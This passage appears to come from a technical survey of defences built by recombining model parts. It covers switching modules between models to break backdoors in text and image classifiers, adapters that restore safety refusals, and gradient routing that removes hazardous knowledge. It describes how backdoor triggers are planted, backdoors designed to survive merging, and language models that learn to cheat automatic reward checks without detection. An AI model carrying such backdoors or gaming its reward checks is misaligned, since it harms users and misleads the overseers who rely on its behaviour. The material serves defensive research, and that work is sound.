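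Parts of different networks must share a common format at the point where they meet. Models with a common ancestor already share one, without a connector or special training, as long as they have the same shape and fine-tuning hasn't moved them too far apart. Bandarkar and colleagues used just 30,000 to 40,000 examples per model and expected longer fine-tuning to make direct swaps harder. The swaps between Qwen models after 10 billion tokens suggest that it takes a lot of training to make models incompatible, at least in their middle layers. Networks without a common ancestor need training for compatibility, a connector or matching anchors, and even then the exchanged parts usually lose some accuracy.

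The part also has to do a job that the rest of the receiving network depends on it to do. A layer from an English model helps a French model if it only improves reasoning, but harms it if the layer helps choose the language of the answer. Which layers are useful can differ from one language to the next, so researchers have to find them by testing.

A part that works in another network adds a skill only if the donor is better than the receiver at something the receiver needs. A donor of equal ability can be enough when the aim is to remove a behaviour, such as a backdoor, by exchanging parts.

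## Breaking a backdoor by switching modules between models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose a company downloads a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model labels any review containing the meaningless word "cf" as negative, but it works well on ordinary reviews, so testing it on those won't reveal the problem. If the company has a second model of the same shape from another source, swapping parts between the two can weaken or disable the backdoor, even if the second model has a backdoor of its own.

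### The attacker and the defender

The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to a target class. A model trained on this data learns the ordinary task and a shortcut from the trigger to the target class. The attacker can then publish the model, or publish the data and let others unknowingly train on it.

Most of the experiments on text use four triggers:

- rare words, such as "cf" or "tq"
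- a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie"
- synonyms that replace some of the original words
- an unusual sentence structure

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has at least two models of the same shape, trained for related tasks, and that any of them may contain a backdoor. The defender can read and edit the weights and has 20 to 50 clean examples per class, but has no training data and doesn't know the trigger or the target class.

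Researchers judge a defence by clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary examples) and attack success (the share of triggered examples that the model puts in the target class). Attack success is rarely zero even without a backdoor, because every model makes mistakes. After training on clean data, RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, put 2.2% to 16.5% of triggered film reviews in the target class.

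### Averaging the weights

The simplest defence is weight averaging, which Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to use against backdoors. Each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the n originals:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)/n

Averaging n models reduces each model's backdoor to about 1/n of its original strength. Suppose the words of a review push the answer towards "positive" by 3 and a trigger pushes it towards "negative" by 5, so the backdoored model answers "negative". Averaging it with one other model might halve the trigger's push to 2.5, which is too weak to change the answer. If the trigger's push were 8, the defender would need to average three models.

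The table shows attack success on film reviews for BERT-base, a smaller language model. The five backdoored models in the fourth column had the four triggers listed and one other.

| Trigger | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Average of five backdoored models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
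| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |

Switching modules among five backdoored models gave better protection than switching them between one backdoored and one clean model. The number of models can therefore matter more than whether they are clean, as long as their backdoors differ. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 93%.

Averaging removes a backdoor less reliably when one model has changed much more than the other. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after averaging. Attackers can also prepare for averaging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked 91.7% of the time after averaging two models, but never after averaging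 six or seven.

### Cutting the path

Finding six suitable models may be hard, so Li and colleagues wanted a defence that works with two. They assume that a backdoor runs along a path through several modules, and that this path differs between models. If neighbouring modules come from different models, no complete path should remain. The combined model should keep the ordinary abilities of the originals, because they share a pretrained ancestor and so use nearly the same internal format.

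The first assumption has some support. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, cite earlier findings that some layers, attention heads and neurons affect attack success much more than others. However, Li and colleagues don't trace the path of any backdoor in their own models, so their evidence that switching modules cuts that path is indirect.

In this method, a module is a single weight matrix, and each transformer layer has six. The query and key matrices determine which earlier or later tokens each token attends to. The value matrix determines what information the token takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The other two are the input and output matrices of the feed-forward network.

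### What the theorem proves

To explain why switching might beat averaging, Li and colleagues analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them. Its pretrained version computes W₂W₁x. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes the weights of model i by ΔW₁ⁱ and ΔW₂ⁱ, so the model computes:

(W₂ + ΔW₂ⁱ)(W₁ + ΔW₁ⁱ)x

Multiplying this out gives the pretrained result, W₂W₁x, plus a backdoor term, Bⁱx, where:

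Bⁱ ≈ W₂ΔW₁ⁱ + ΔW₂ⁱW₁

The approximation leaves out the product of the two changes, which was usually less than 4% as large as the rest in their simulations.

Two backdoored models, i and j, can exchange layers in two ways. Model ij has the first layer of i and the second layer of j, and model ji has the reverse. Let d be the distance between two models' outputs for the same input. Theorem 1 states that:

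d(average, i) + d(average, j) ≤ ½ [d(ij, i) + d(ij, j) + d(ji, i) + d(ji, j)]

The switched models are on average at least as far from the two backdoored originals as the averaged model is. This is because the averaged model is halfway between the two switched models, so its difference from model i is the mean of their differences from model i. By the triangle inequality, the length of that mean can't exceed the mean of the two differences' lengths. The same holds for model j.

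A greater distance from the backdoored models doesn't necessarily mean a weaker backdoor, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign of one. For example, suppose the two pretrained weights and the input are all 1. Fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the first weight of model i and 0.2 to the second weight of model j.

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Backdoor term | Total distance from i and j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
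| i | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| j | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ij | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ji | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The theorem holds, since 0 is less than 0.4. But although both switched models are equally far from the originals, one has no backdoor and the other has a backdoor twice as strong as the originals'.

In this analysis the two switched models always tie on total distance, because ij is as far from i as ji is from j, and as far from j as ji is from i. Their backdoor terms also always add up to the same sum as the originals', as in 0 + 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2 here. Li and colleagues use this equal sum to argue that switching preserves a model's usefulness, since they count any departure from the pretrained result as lost usefulness. But the same term is the backdoor, so the two switched models together keep all of it.

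Switching could still work if the defender can tell which switched model is safer. It could also work because real networks are nonlinear, so half a path may have no effect on the answer, just as a push of 2.5 cannot overcome an opposing push of 3.

Li and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of two-layer networks, some nonlinear. The switched models' backdoor terms differed more in direction from the original models' backdoors than the averaged models' terms did. However, they rescaled every term to the same length and compared only directions, so terms of 0.2 and 0.4 would have counted as identical. The simulated backdoors were also random changes to what the network computes, with no trigger.

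### Searching for an arrangement

RoBERTa-large has 24 layers of six modules, or 144 positions to fill. With two models there are 2 to the power of 144 arrangements, so Li and colleagues search for a good one using a score:

score = −A − C − R − U + D

- A counts neighbouring modules within a layer that come from the same model.
- C counts direct connections between one layer and the next where both modules come from the same model.
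- R counts such pairs among modules connected through the residual stream. A pair one layer apart counts for 0.5, and each further layer halves this.
- U measures how unevenly the arrangement divides each type of module between the models.
- D is the number of different patterns among the layers, and is the only term that raises the score.

The arrangement used for RoBERTa-large scores −48 − 15 − 24 − 0 + 12 = −75. The score is negative because two models aren't enough for every pair of neighbouring modules to come from different models. The best arrangements found scored −26 with three models and −11 with four.

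An evolutionary algorithm finds the arrangements. It starts with a set of random arrangements. In each round, it picks a high-scoring one, changes it slightly, scores the new version and discards the lowest scorers. Two million rounds took 2.6 hours on one desktop processor.

The search uses only the shape of the network, not its weights or any data, so the resulting arrangement can be reused. Li and colleagues applied the same one to RoBERTa-large, BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. Once an arrangement exists, merging two models takes 16 seconds. But without weights or data, the search can't account for where a particular backdoor is.

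It's unclear how well the score predicts protection. Li and colleagues combined a clean model with one that had the rare-word backdoor. An arrangement from a search they stopped early (score −94) left attack success at 39.4%, about the same as averaging, while the adopted arrangement reduced it to 12.2%. But on another pair, three full searches reached similar scores, between −72 and −77, and attack success ranged from 22.0% to 30.0%.

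Dropping one rule at a time usually weakened the defence. Dropping the rule about consecutive layers did the most harm, raising attack success by 10 to 25 percentage points on three pairs of models. But dropping the rule about neighbours within a layer lowered attack success by 10.7 points on one of these pairs. Li and colleagues don't compare their arrangements with random ones, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the rules rather than from mixing modules in any order.

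### Picking the safer candidate

An arrangement specifies which positions get modules from the same model, but not which model that is. Two models therefore give two candidates, like ij and ji above. The defender picks one in three steps.

1. For every class, they take each original model and the averaged model and adjust a random input until the model assigns it to that class. They record the activity this input produces in the final layer, and compare it with the activity produced by clean examples from other classes. The class with the greatest total difference is the suspected target.
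2. They keep the averaged model's activity for the suspected class as an approximate picture of what a trigger does.
3. They run clean examples from the other classes through each candidate, and choose the candidate whose activity is least similar to that picture.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, and the whole selection takes less than a minute. It adjusts inputs, not weights, so the merged model still needs no training.

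Li and colleagues tested the selection on six pairs of backdoored RoBERTa-large models. Attack success averaged 32.4% for the chosen candidates, 41.9% for the rejected ones and 40.2% for weight averaging. Picking candidates at random would have given about 37.2%. Switching alone therefore accounts for 3.0 points of the method's 7.8-point improvement over averaging, and the selection accounts for the other 4.8.

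The gap was largest for the pair with rare-word and synonym triggers, where attack success was 40.4% for the chosen candidate and 72.4% for the rejected one. Averaging gave 62.2%, so switching to the rejected candidate would have been worse than averaging. The selection method chose the better candidate in four of the six pairs. In the other two, its choice was worse by 0.2 and 3.3 points. The method worked about as well for RoBERTa-large with 20 clean examples per class as with 50.

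### Results on text

The table shows the average attack success rate on film reviews when Li and colleagues combined two RoBERTa-large models. Without a defence, the rate was between 96.5% and 100%.

| Models combined | Weight averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and rare words | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Clean and fixed sentence | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Clean and synonyms | 43.3% | 39.0% |
| Clean and sentence structure | 24.9% | 25.5% |
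| Rare words and fixed sentence | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Rare words and synonyms | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Synonyms and sentence structure | 51.1% | 52.9% |

They tested ten such pairs on each of three datasets: film reviews, news articles, and pairs of sentences where the model predicts whether one follows from the other. The benefit depends strongly on the trigger. In all 21 pairs that included a rare-word or fixed-sentence trigger, attacks succeeded less often with switching than with averaging, by 10.7 points on average. Switching did worse than averaging in six of the other nine pairs, whose only triggers were synonyms or sentence structure. Those triggers are ordinary language spread through the sentence, so models may process them with the same weights they use for everything else. Switching would then have no separate backdoor mechanism to disrupt, though nobody has checked this.

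In every pair, clean accuracy was within one point of the accuracy from averaging. But attack success often remained far above that of a clean model, and a model is still unsafe to use if the trigger works 40% of the time.

The advantage also shrank when the attacker poisoned less of the training data. Across three pairs, switching beat averaging by 14.7 points when 20% of the examples were poisoned and by 7.9 points when 10% were. At 1%, switching did worse by 1.0 point, mainly because of one pair where attack success was 50.9% with switching and 42.8% with averaging. The lower rates matter because an attacker who slips examples into a large public dataset is unlikely to control a fifth of it.

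Adding a third model lowers attack success more than switching modules between two models instead of averaging their weights. Across four combinations of three backdoored models, mean attack success was 14.3% with weight averaging and 13.8% with module switching. Switching is therefore mainly useful to someone who can find only two models.

### Results on images

For images, Li and colleagues used a 12-layer vision transformer and two convolutional networks. The table shows some of the results for pairs of backdoored models. The triggers were a small patch, a physical object, a slight warping of the picture, or another transformation of the whole picture. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

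| Network and pictures | Triggers | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, switching | Clean accuracy, averaging | Clean accuracy, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Patch and object | 39.5% | 18.5% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Patch and transformation | 26.4% | 21.4% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer, TinyImageNet | Patch and object | 47.2% | 38.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
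| Vision transformer, TinyImageNet | Patch and warping | 8.6% | 0.4% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Patch and transformation | 12.0% | 11.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging two models often removed the backdoors almost completely, which left little for switching to improve. On TinyImageNet, switching protected better than averaging, but its clean accuracy was up to 4 points lower. In ResNet-18, switching reduced clean accuracy by almost 2 points and brought no clear benefit.

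### Using suspect data to guide the exchange

A defender who still has some of the training data can look for the modules that matter to the backdoor. Tong and colleagues do this with one backdoored model and one other model, called the proxy. They treat a random sample of the data as mostly clean, and examples that the backdoored model classifies with unusual confidence as probably poisoned. They start by replacing every module with the proxy's. Then they restore the original modules one layer or one type of module at a time, and keep the version that best balances removing the backdoor with preserving accuracy.

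For a RoBERTa-large model that sorts news articles, the proxy was a model trained on a different collection of news. Switching modules between the two models reduced attack success to between 2.4% and 6.5%, while averaging them left it between 78.0% and 97.8%. Switching lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points, to between 90.4% and 92.6%. The proxy alone scored only 70.2%, so the merged model kept most of the original's skill.

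These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used different second models and no training data. But they suggest that knowing even roughly which modules the backdoor uses helps a great deal.

### When the models share a backdoor

Switching modules cannot remove a backdoor if every available module comes from a model with the same backdoor. When Tong and colleagues gave the proxy the same rare-word trigger as the original model, attack success stayed at 100%. It fell to 6.9% when the proxy's trigger used different rare words, and to 4.5% when the proxy's trigger was a sentence structure.

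Li and colleagues also tested a milder case, using four models in two pairs, with each pair sharing a backdoor. Average attack success for the three combinations was 20.5%, 55.7% and 33.3% with switching, compared with 31.9%, 62.2% and 46.4% with averaging. The averaging scores match those for two models to within a rounding error, as they would if the models in each pair were exact copies, because averaging two copies of each model gives the same result as averaging one of each. If they were copies, the test doesn't show what happens when separately trained models learn the same trigger, since those models might place it differently.

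Li and colleagues also tested what they describe as an identical attack, in which two models had the same trigger words but opposite target classes. Switching modules reduced average attack success from 40.2% to 27.4%. This case is easier to defend against than one where both models send the trigger to the same class, because the two backdoors work against each other.

### Attackers who know the defence

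*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, recommends always including an attacker who adapts to the defence. Li and colleagues tested one who knows the arrangement the defender adopted and trains the backdoor into the modules that arrangement keeps. The defender responds by running a new search and using an arrangement it finds. When Li and colleagues combined the attacker's model with one that had the fixed-sentence trigger, attack success was 14.3% with one new arrangement and 31.5% with another, compared with 34.5% for averaging.

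The paper doesn't report the result for the arrangement that the attacker knew, so it isn't clear how much harm the attacker's preparation would have done. The defence works here only if the defender's choice of arrangement stays secret. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who prepares for module switching in general rather than for one arrangement.

The new arrangements may also be less different than they look. Li and colleagues point out that three of their arrangements agree at only 10 of 144 positions, whereas three random arrangements would agree at about 36. Agreement below chance suggests that some of the arrangements are partly mirror images of others, with the two models' roles exchanged. A perfect mirror image differs from the original at every position but produces the same two candidates.

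Merging can also spread a backdoor instead of removing it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) attributes this risk to the attacker's full access to the pretrained model that all the merged models share. The shared model makes modules exchangeable, but access to it also helps an attacker design a backdoor that survives the exchange.

A backdoor can remain in a model even if attacks rarely succeed after a repair. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested several methods of removing backdoors from image classifiers and found that most of them left a backdoor that an attacker could reactivate. Li and colleagues did not test whether backdoors can be reactivated after their repair.

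### Larger models and written answers

Li and colleagues tested module switching only on classifiers, the largest of which have a few hundred million weights. Tong and colleagues' guided method also worked on film-review classifiers made from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, which have about seven billion weights each. Attack success fell from at least 95.9% to between 3.5% and 16.4%, close to the level of clean models. Clean accuracy was between 91.1% and 94.5%.

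In a model that writes text, a trigger can change a whole answer, not just a label. Arora and colleagues tested weight averaging on a model with a backdoor that made it write a harmful string. Averaging its weights with those of one clean model reduced attack success from 98.5% to 2.0%. On four ordinary benchmarks, the merged model scored higher than the backdoored model but lower than the clean one, so a defender who already had the clean model would have no reason to use the merged one. The test would be more useful with two backdoored models, or with a clean model that lacks a skill the backdoored one has.

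Two later defences for large language models need some training before the repair, which module switching avoids. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and then merges it with the backdoored one. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models to learn how a backdoor changes the weights, then suppresses similar changes in the suspect model.

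## Replacing, adding and removing parts to make a model safer

Switching modules can weaken a hidden backdoor, but many safety problems are not hidden. An image classifier may be bad at recognising one important class. A language model may stop refusing dangerous requests after someone fine-tunes it, or it may contain knowledge that its developer doesn't want every user to have. Developers can try to replace the part that handles the weak class, add a part that restores the refusals, or remove the part that holds the knowledge. All of these changes involve training, but often not of the model that needs the repair.

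### Replacing the module for one class

*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* describes repairing a classifier much as developers patch a program. For example, if a weak classifier often misclassifies trucks, a developer can split a stronger classifier into one module per class and combine the truck module with the weak classifier.

Each module is a selection of the strong network's convolution kernels. VGG16 has 4,224 kernels, too many to test every selection, so the researchers built two tools to find a good selection.

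CNNSplitter uses a genetic algorithm. It ranks the kernels in each layer by how strongly they respond to pictures of the class, and puts kernels of similar rank into groups that it keeps or drops together. Each candidate module is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per group. The algorithm keeps the best strings, swaps sections between them, flips a few digits at random and repeats. Swapping the second halves of 1101 and 0110, for example, gives 1110 and 0101. A set of candidates scores well if the modules are accurate and differ from one another. The search changes no weights, but it is slow because it tests so many candidates.

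GradSplitter learns the selection with gradients instead. Each module gets a mask over the kernels and a small "head" that outputs yes or no, like Kingetsu and colleagues' grafting layer. GradSplitter trains all the masks and heads together, and the training error grows with both wrong outputs and the number of kernels kept. The modules kept 36.88% of the kernels on average, and recombining all the modules of a network lowered its accuracy by 0.58%. GradSplitter's modules had 19.88% fewer kernels than CNNSplitter's and worked better as patches.

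The researchers patched classifiers that were too simple, had trained too little or had memorised their training pictures. Patching with GradSplitter raised precision (the share of pictures labelled "truck" that really show trucks) by an average of 17.13%, and recall (the share of truck pictures that get that label) by an average of 4.95%. The patches therefore helped mainly by rejecting pictures of other things. Higher recall would be more useful if the danger is that the classifier overlooks a truck.

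Precision and recall for one class don't measure performance on the others, and Pan and Rajan's replacements usually didn't raise overall accuracy. Running the extra module also takes time and memory.

A developer who has a stronger classifier could use it instead of patching the weaker one. Patching makes more sense when different models are best at different classes. In a separate test, the researchers built whole classifiers from the best available module for each class. These classifiers were 5.18% more accurate on average than the best existing model, but 2.46% less accurate than models trained from scratch for the task.

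### Adding a safety adapter

Fine-tuning a language model for a harmless job, such as sorting news articles, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. The developer could repeat the safety training after every update, but this is expensive and may interfere with the new skill. Several researchers have instead tried to store the safety training in a reusable adapter, which is a small set of weights added to a finished model.

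The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, but if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains only about 131,000.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) make their adapter from two versions of one model: the original, which has had safety training, and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened. They attach an adapter to every layer of the copy and train only the adapters, to make the copy answer harmful requests as safely as the original while still answering harmless ones normally. They then keep only the adapters on layers that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the adapters on 70% of the layers worked better than keeping them on all the layers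 or only half.

To protect a fine-tuned model with the same architecture, they change each selected layer as follows:

W ← W + α · BA

B and A stay fixed, and each layer has a single number, α. It starts at 1, and brief training on a few safety examples adjusts it. One penalty keeps α close to 1, and another pushes it towards 0 in layers where the adapter isn't useful. A model with 28 layers therefore needs about 20 new numbers.

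Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on four tasks each and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. The table shows averages. The harmful-response rate is the share of these requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmful-response rate, original | After fine-tuning | With adapter | Task accuracy, fine-tuned | Task accuracy, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 51% | 29% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
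| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 43% | 32% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 42% | 33% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23% | 24% | 12% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 40% | 36% | 91.0% | 90.3% |

The adapter lowered the harmful-response rate in every model, and task accuracy barely changed. But the model answers all four tasks with a label, so task accuracy wouldn't show whether it had started refusing harmless requests.

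Adding the adapter produced most of the benefit, and adjusting α contributed little more. On one collection of requests, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 49.6% of the time. Adding the adapter with every α left at 1 lowered the rate to about 36%, and adjusting α lowered it to 34.6%. The adapter therefore works in models it was not trained with, which makes this a fairly clear case of recomposition.

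The high rates that remain depend heavily on the judge. The figures in the table come from a model built to moderate content. When Wang and colleagues used a different language model to judge 2,400 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, it classified 80 as harmful after fine-tuning and 11 with the adapter. The rate of harmful answers fell under both judges, but the two judges' rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

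*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one adapter that can be added, unchanged, to any model fine-tuned from the same base. Training alternates between two steps. The first fine-tunes a copy of the base model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, which erodes its safety a little further each time. The second trains the adapter to restore refusals in the copy without harming its performance on ordinary tasks. The adapter therefore learns to repair both slight and severe damage.

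The adapter was tested on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B that had been fine-tuned on harmful examples, in some cases mixed with ordinary ones. It raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1–20% with no defence to 94–100%. Accuracy on summaries, database queries and maths problems changed by at most 1.7 points.

### Rewriting an adapter

Many people download adapters that specialise a base model in a subject such as medicine or law. If the base model never learned to refuse harmful requests, the combined model's refusals depend entirely on the adapter. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) found that such models gave harmful answers 69.8% of the time when the adapter's training included no safety examples, and 1.4% of the time when it included some.

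People who download an adapter usually have neither its training data nor a set of safety examples. Arazzi and colleagues therefore built NeWTral, a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs safer ones. To train it, they made pairs of adapters for various subjects, with one adapter trained only on the subject and the other also trained on safety examples. NeWTral learned to turn the unsafe adapter into the safe one. Once trained, it can rewrite a new adapter in a single pass.

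Across four families of models and eight subjects, NeWTral lowered the harmful-response rate from about 70% to 13%, while the models kept about 88% of their subject knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public collection. Using it requires no training, but each base model needs its own version, trained on pairs of adapters for that model.

NeWTral is better described as a learned edit than as recomposition. SafeGene and TRACE add an unchanged part to another model, but NeWTral replaces the weights of the part itself and leaves no separate safety module behind. Arazzi and colleagues found that a network trained to make such edits can achieve safety by turning every adapter into nearly the same generic one, which destroys the adapters' expertise. NeWTral limits this by blending a cautious rewrite with an aggressive one, choosing the proportions separately for each matrix.

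The NeWTral paper also raises doubt about reusable safety adapters. It found that the changes that made adapters for one subject safe pointed in almost unrelated directions to those for another, and concludes that no single fixed correction can repair every adapter. Yet TRACE uses a single correction per base model and works well. One likely reason is that SafeGene and TRACE start from models that already learned to refuse, so their adapters only need to strengthen refusals that fine-tuning weakened, while NeWTral has to supply refusals that the base model never had. Unrelated directions also don't rule out a common solution, because several different changes to the weights could produce refusals.

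### Training knowledge into removable weights

Removing knowledge is harder than adding a safeguard because ordinary training doesn't keep each subject in a known place. Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model to perform badly on a subject, but a little more fine-tuning often brings the ability back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead choose in advance where the model will learn a subject. In its simplest form, the method changes the usual training step for each weight w to:

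w ← w − α · m · g

Here g is the gradient, α is the step size and m is a mask that depends on the example. For ordinary text, m is 1 for every weight. For text about virology, m is 0 for most weights and 1 for a small reserved set, so training on it changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on general web text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. The removal became selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and then trained it briefly on two virology documents. The remaining effect was modest,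 with error 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. They do this by switching those weights off while the model makes its prediction on some examples that are clearly not about the chosen subject. They call the method selective gradient masking.

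Researchers used selective gradient masking to try to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained other models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and some also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either kind of filtering, and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, as if about 5% of the training compute had been wasted.

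Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology text and other text until they predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| How the biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects too | 350 | 92 million tokens |
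| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Wikipedia's biology articles made up about 137 million tokens of the original training data. The model with the deleted weights therefore had to train on about two thirds as much biology text as an ordinary model originally did.

### Why not just filter the data?

Filtering the training data also prevents a model from learning a subject, and it is simpler. However, it depends on finding nearly all the relevant text, which is difficult in a large collection, and the whole network learns from any text the filter misses.

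Gradient routing still partly works when some of the relevant text is unlabelled, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights are good at biology, they also help to predict unlabelled biology text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from that text. When training a small bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

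*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects in one model and to much larger sizes. Its design, GRAM, gives each layer a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model processes virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only half the time. The developer can later switch off any module, so one training run replaces training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects.

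They use a compute ratio to measure what remains. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. The table shows results for a small model trained on children's stories. Its removable modules hold story topics such as alien encounters.

| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after brief fine-tuning |
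|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to filtering on every measure, and it did much better than filtering when only half the training data was labelled. In a model with 800 million weights, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

With complete labels, GRAM performed similarly to filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed the chosen subjects more thoroughly as the models grew. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, so the trend there is less certain. Switching on all four modules together did not harm performance on the subjects that the model was meant to keep, although training had never run them all at once. The modules can therefore be combined as well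 as separated. By contrast, LoRA adapters trained for the same subjects usually interfered with one another when used together.

### Removing a bad habit

Developers can use the same approach on behaviour. They often train language models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task properly. A second program can look for this cheating and lower the reward, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the program doesn't detect.

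Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the program only to decide which weights to update, and leave the reward unchanged. They add two adapters to the model. Flagged answers update only one of them, and all other answers update both. After training, they delete the adapter that learned from the flagged answers.

In Qwen3-8B, lowering the reward for detected cheating left the model cheating undetected about 26% of the time. With the routing method, deleting one adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to almost zero. The model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, so it had kept much of the skill it learned. When both adapters were trained on every answer and one was then deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing itself mattered.

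Deleting the adapter can remove some useful skill, because the adapter also learns from honest answers. Ward and colleagues report that their method often performs worse on the intended task than lowering the reward does. The method can also fail to remove cheating if what the adapter learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

### Leaving out a separately trained expert

A developer can be more certain of what a part contains if no other part trained on the same data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a mixture of experts in which different organisations could each train an expert on private data. They simulated this with seven datasets, including news, code and maths.

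Each owner starts with the same public model of 7 billion weights. They copy its plain layers of neurons to make a new expert, place it beside the frozen original, and train only the expert and its part of the router. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen original, the experts can later work together without joint training. In a smaller test with four experts, the joined model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 38.8 when the experts had not trained beside the original.

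The user withdraws a collection by leaving out its expert and the matching row of the router. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected other tasks. Since no other weights were trained on that collection, its influence is completely gone. Gradient routing can't guarantee this, because some information may leak into the rest of the network.

Removing all the data on a subject doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability in it. The public model scored 76.0 on writing news even though its training data excluded news articles, compared with 80.7 for the full model with all its experts. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from general text. Leaving out the maths data would probably have a much larger effect, since the public model scored only 8.2 on maths, compared with 48.5 for the full model.

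### Does the ability leave with the part?

An unwanted ability may depend on knowledge outside the removed part. Even the filtered model in the children's stories experiment reached a ratio of 0.78 on topics it had never seen, because stories on different topics share most of their language. Knowledge of dangerous viruses also overlaps with ordinary biology and medicine. A narrow removal leaves this shared knowledge in the model, and removing it too would make the model less useful to doctors. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

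A fair test is therefore to compare the edited model with one that never saw the material. If traces of the material remain in other weights, the edited model should regain the ability sooner. In the Wikipedia experiment it did so no sooner than the filtered models, and brief fine-tuning restored about as much ability in GRAM as in a filtered model. This is good evidence that little specific knowledge remained outside the deleted weights. However, Shilov and colleagues' edited model was slightly worse in general, which could also slow its relearning. When they compared it with equally weak filtered models, its recovery eventually matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

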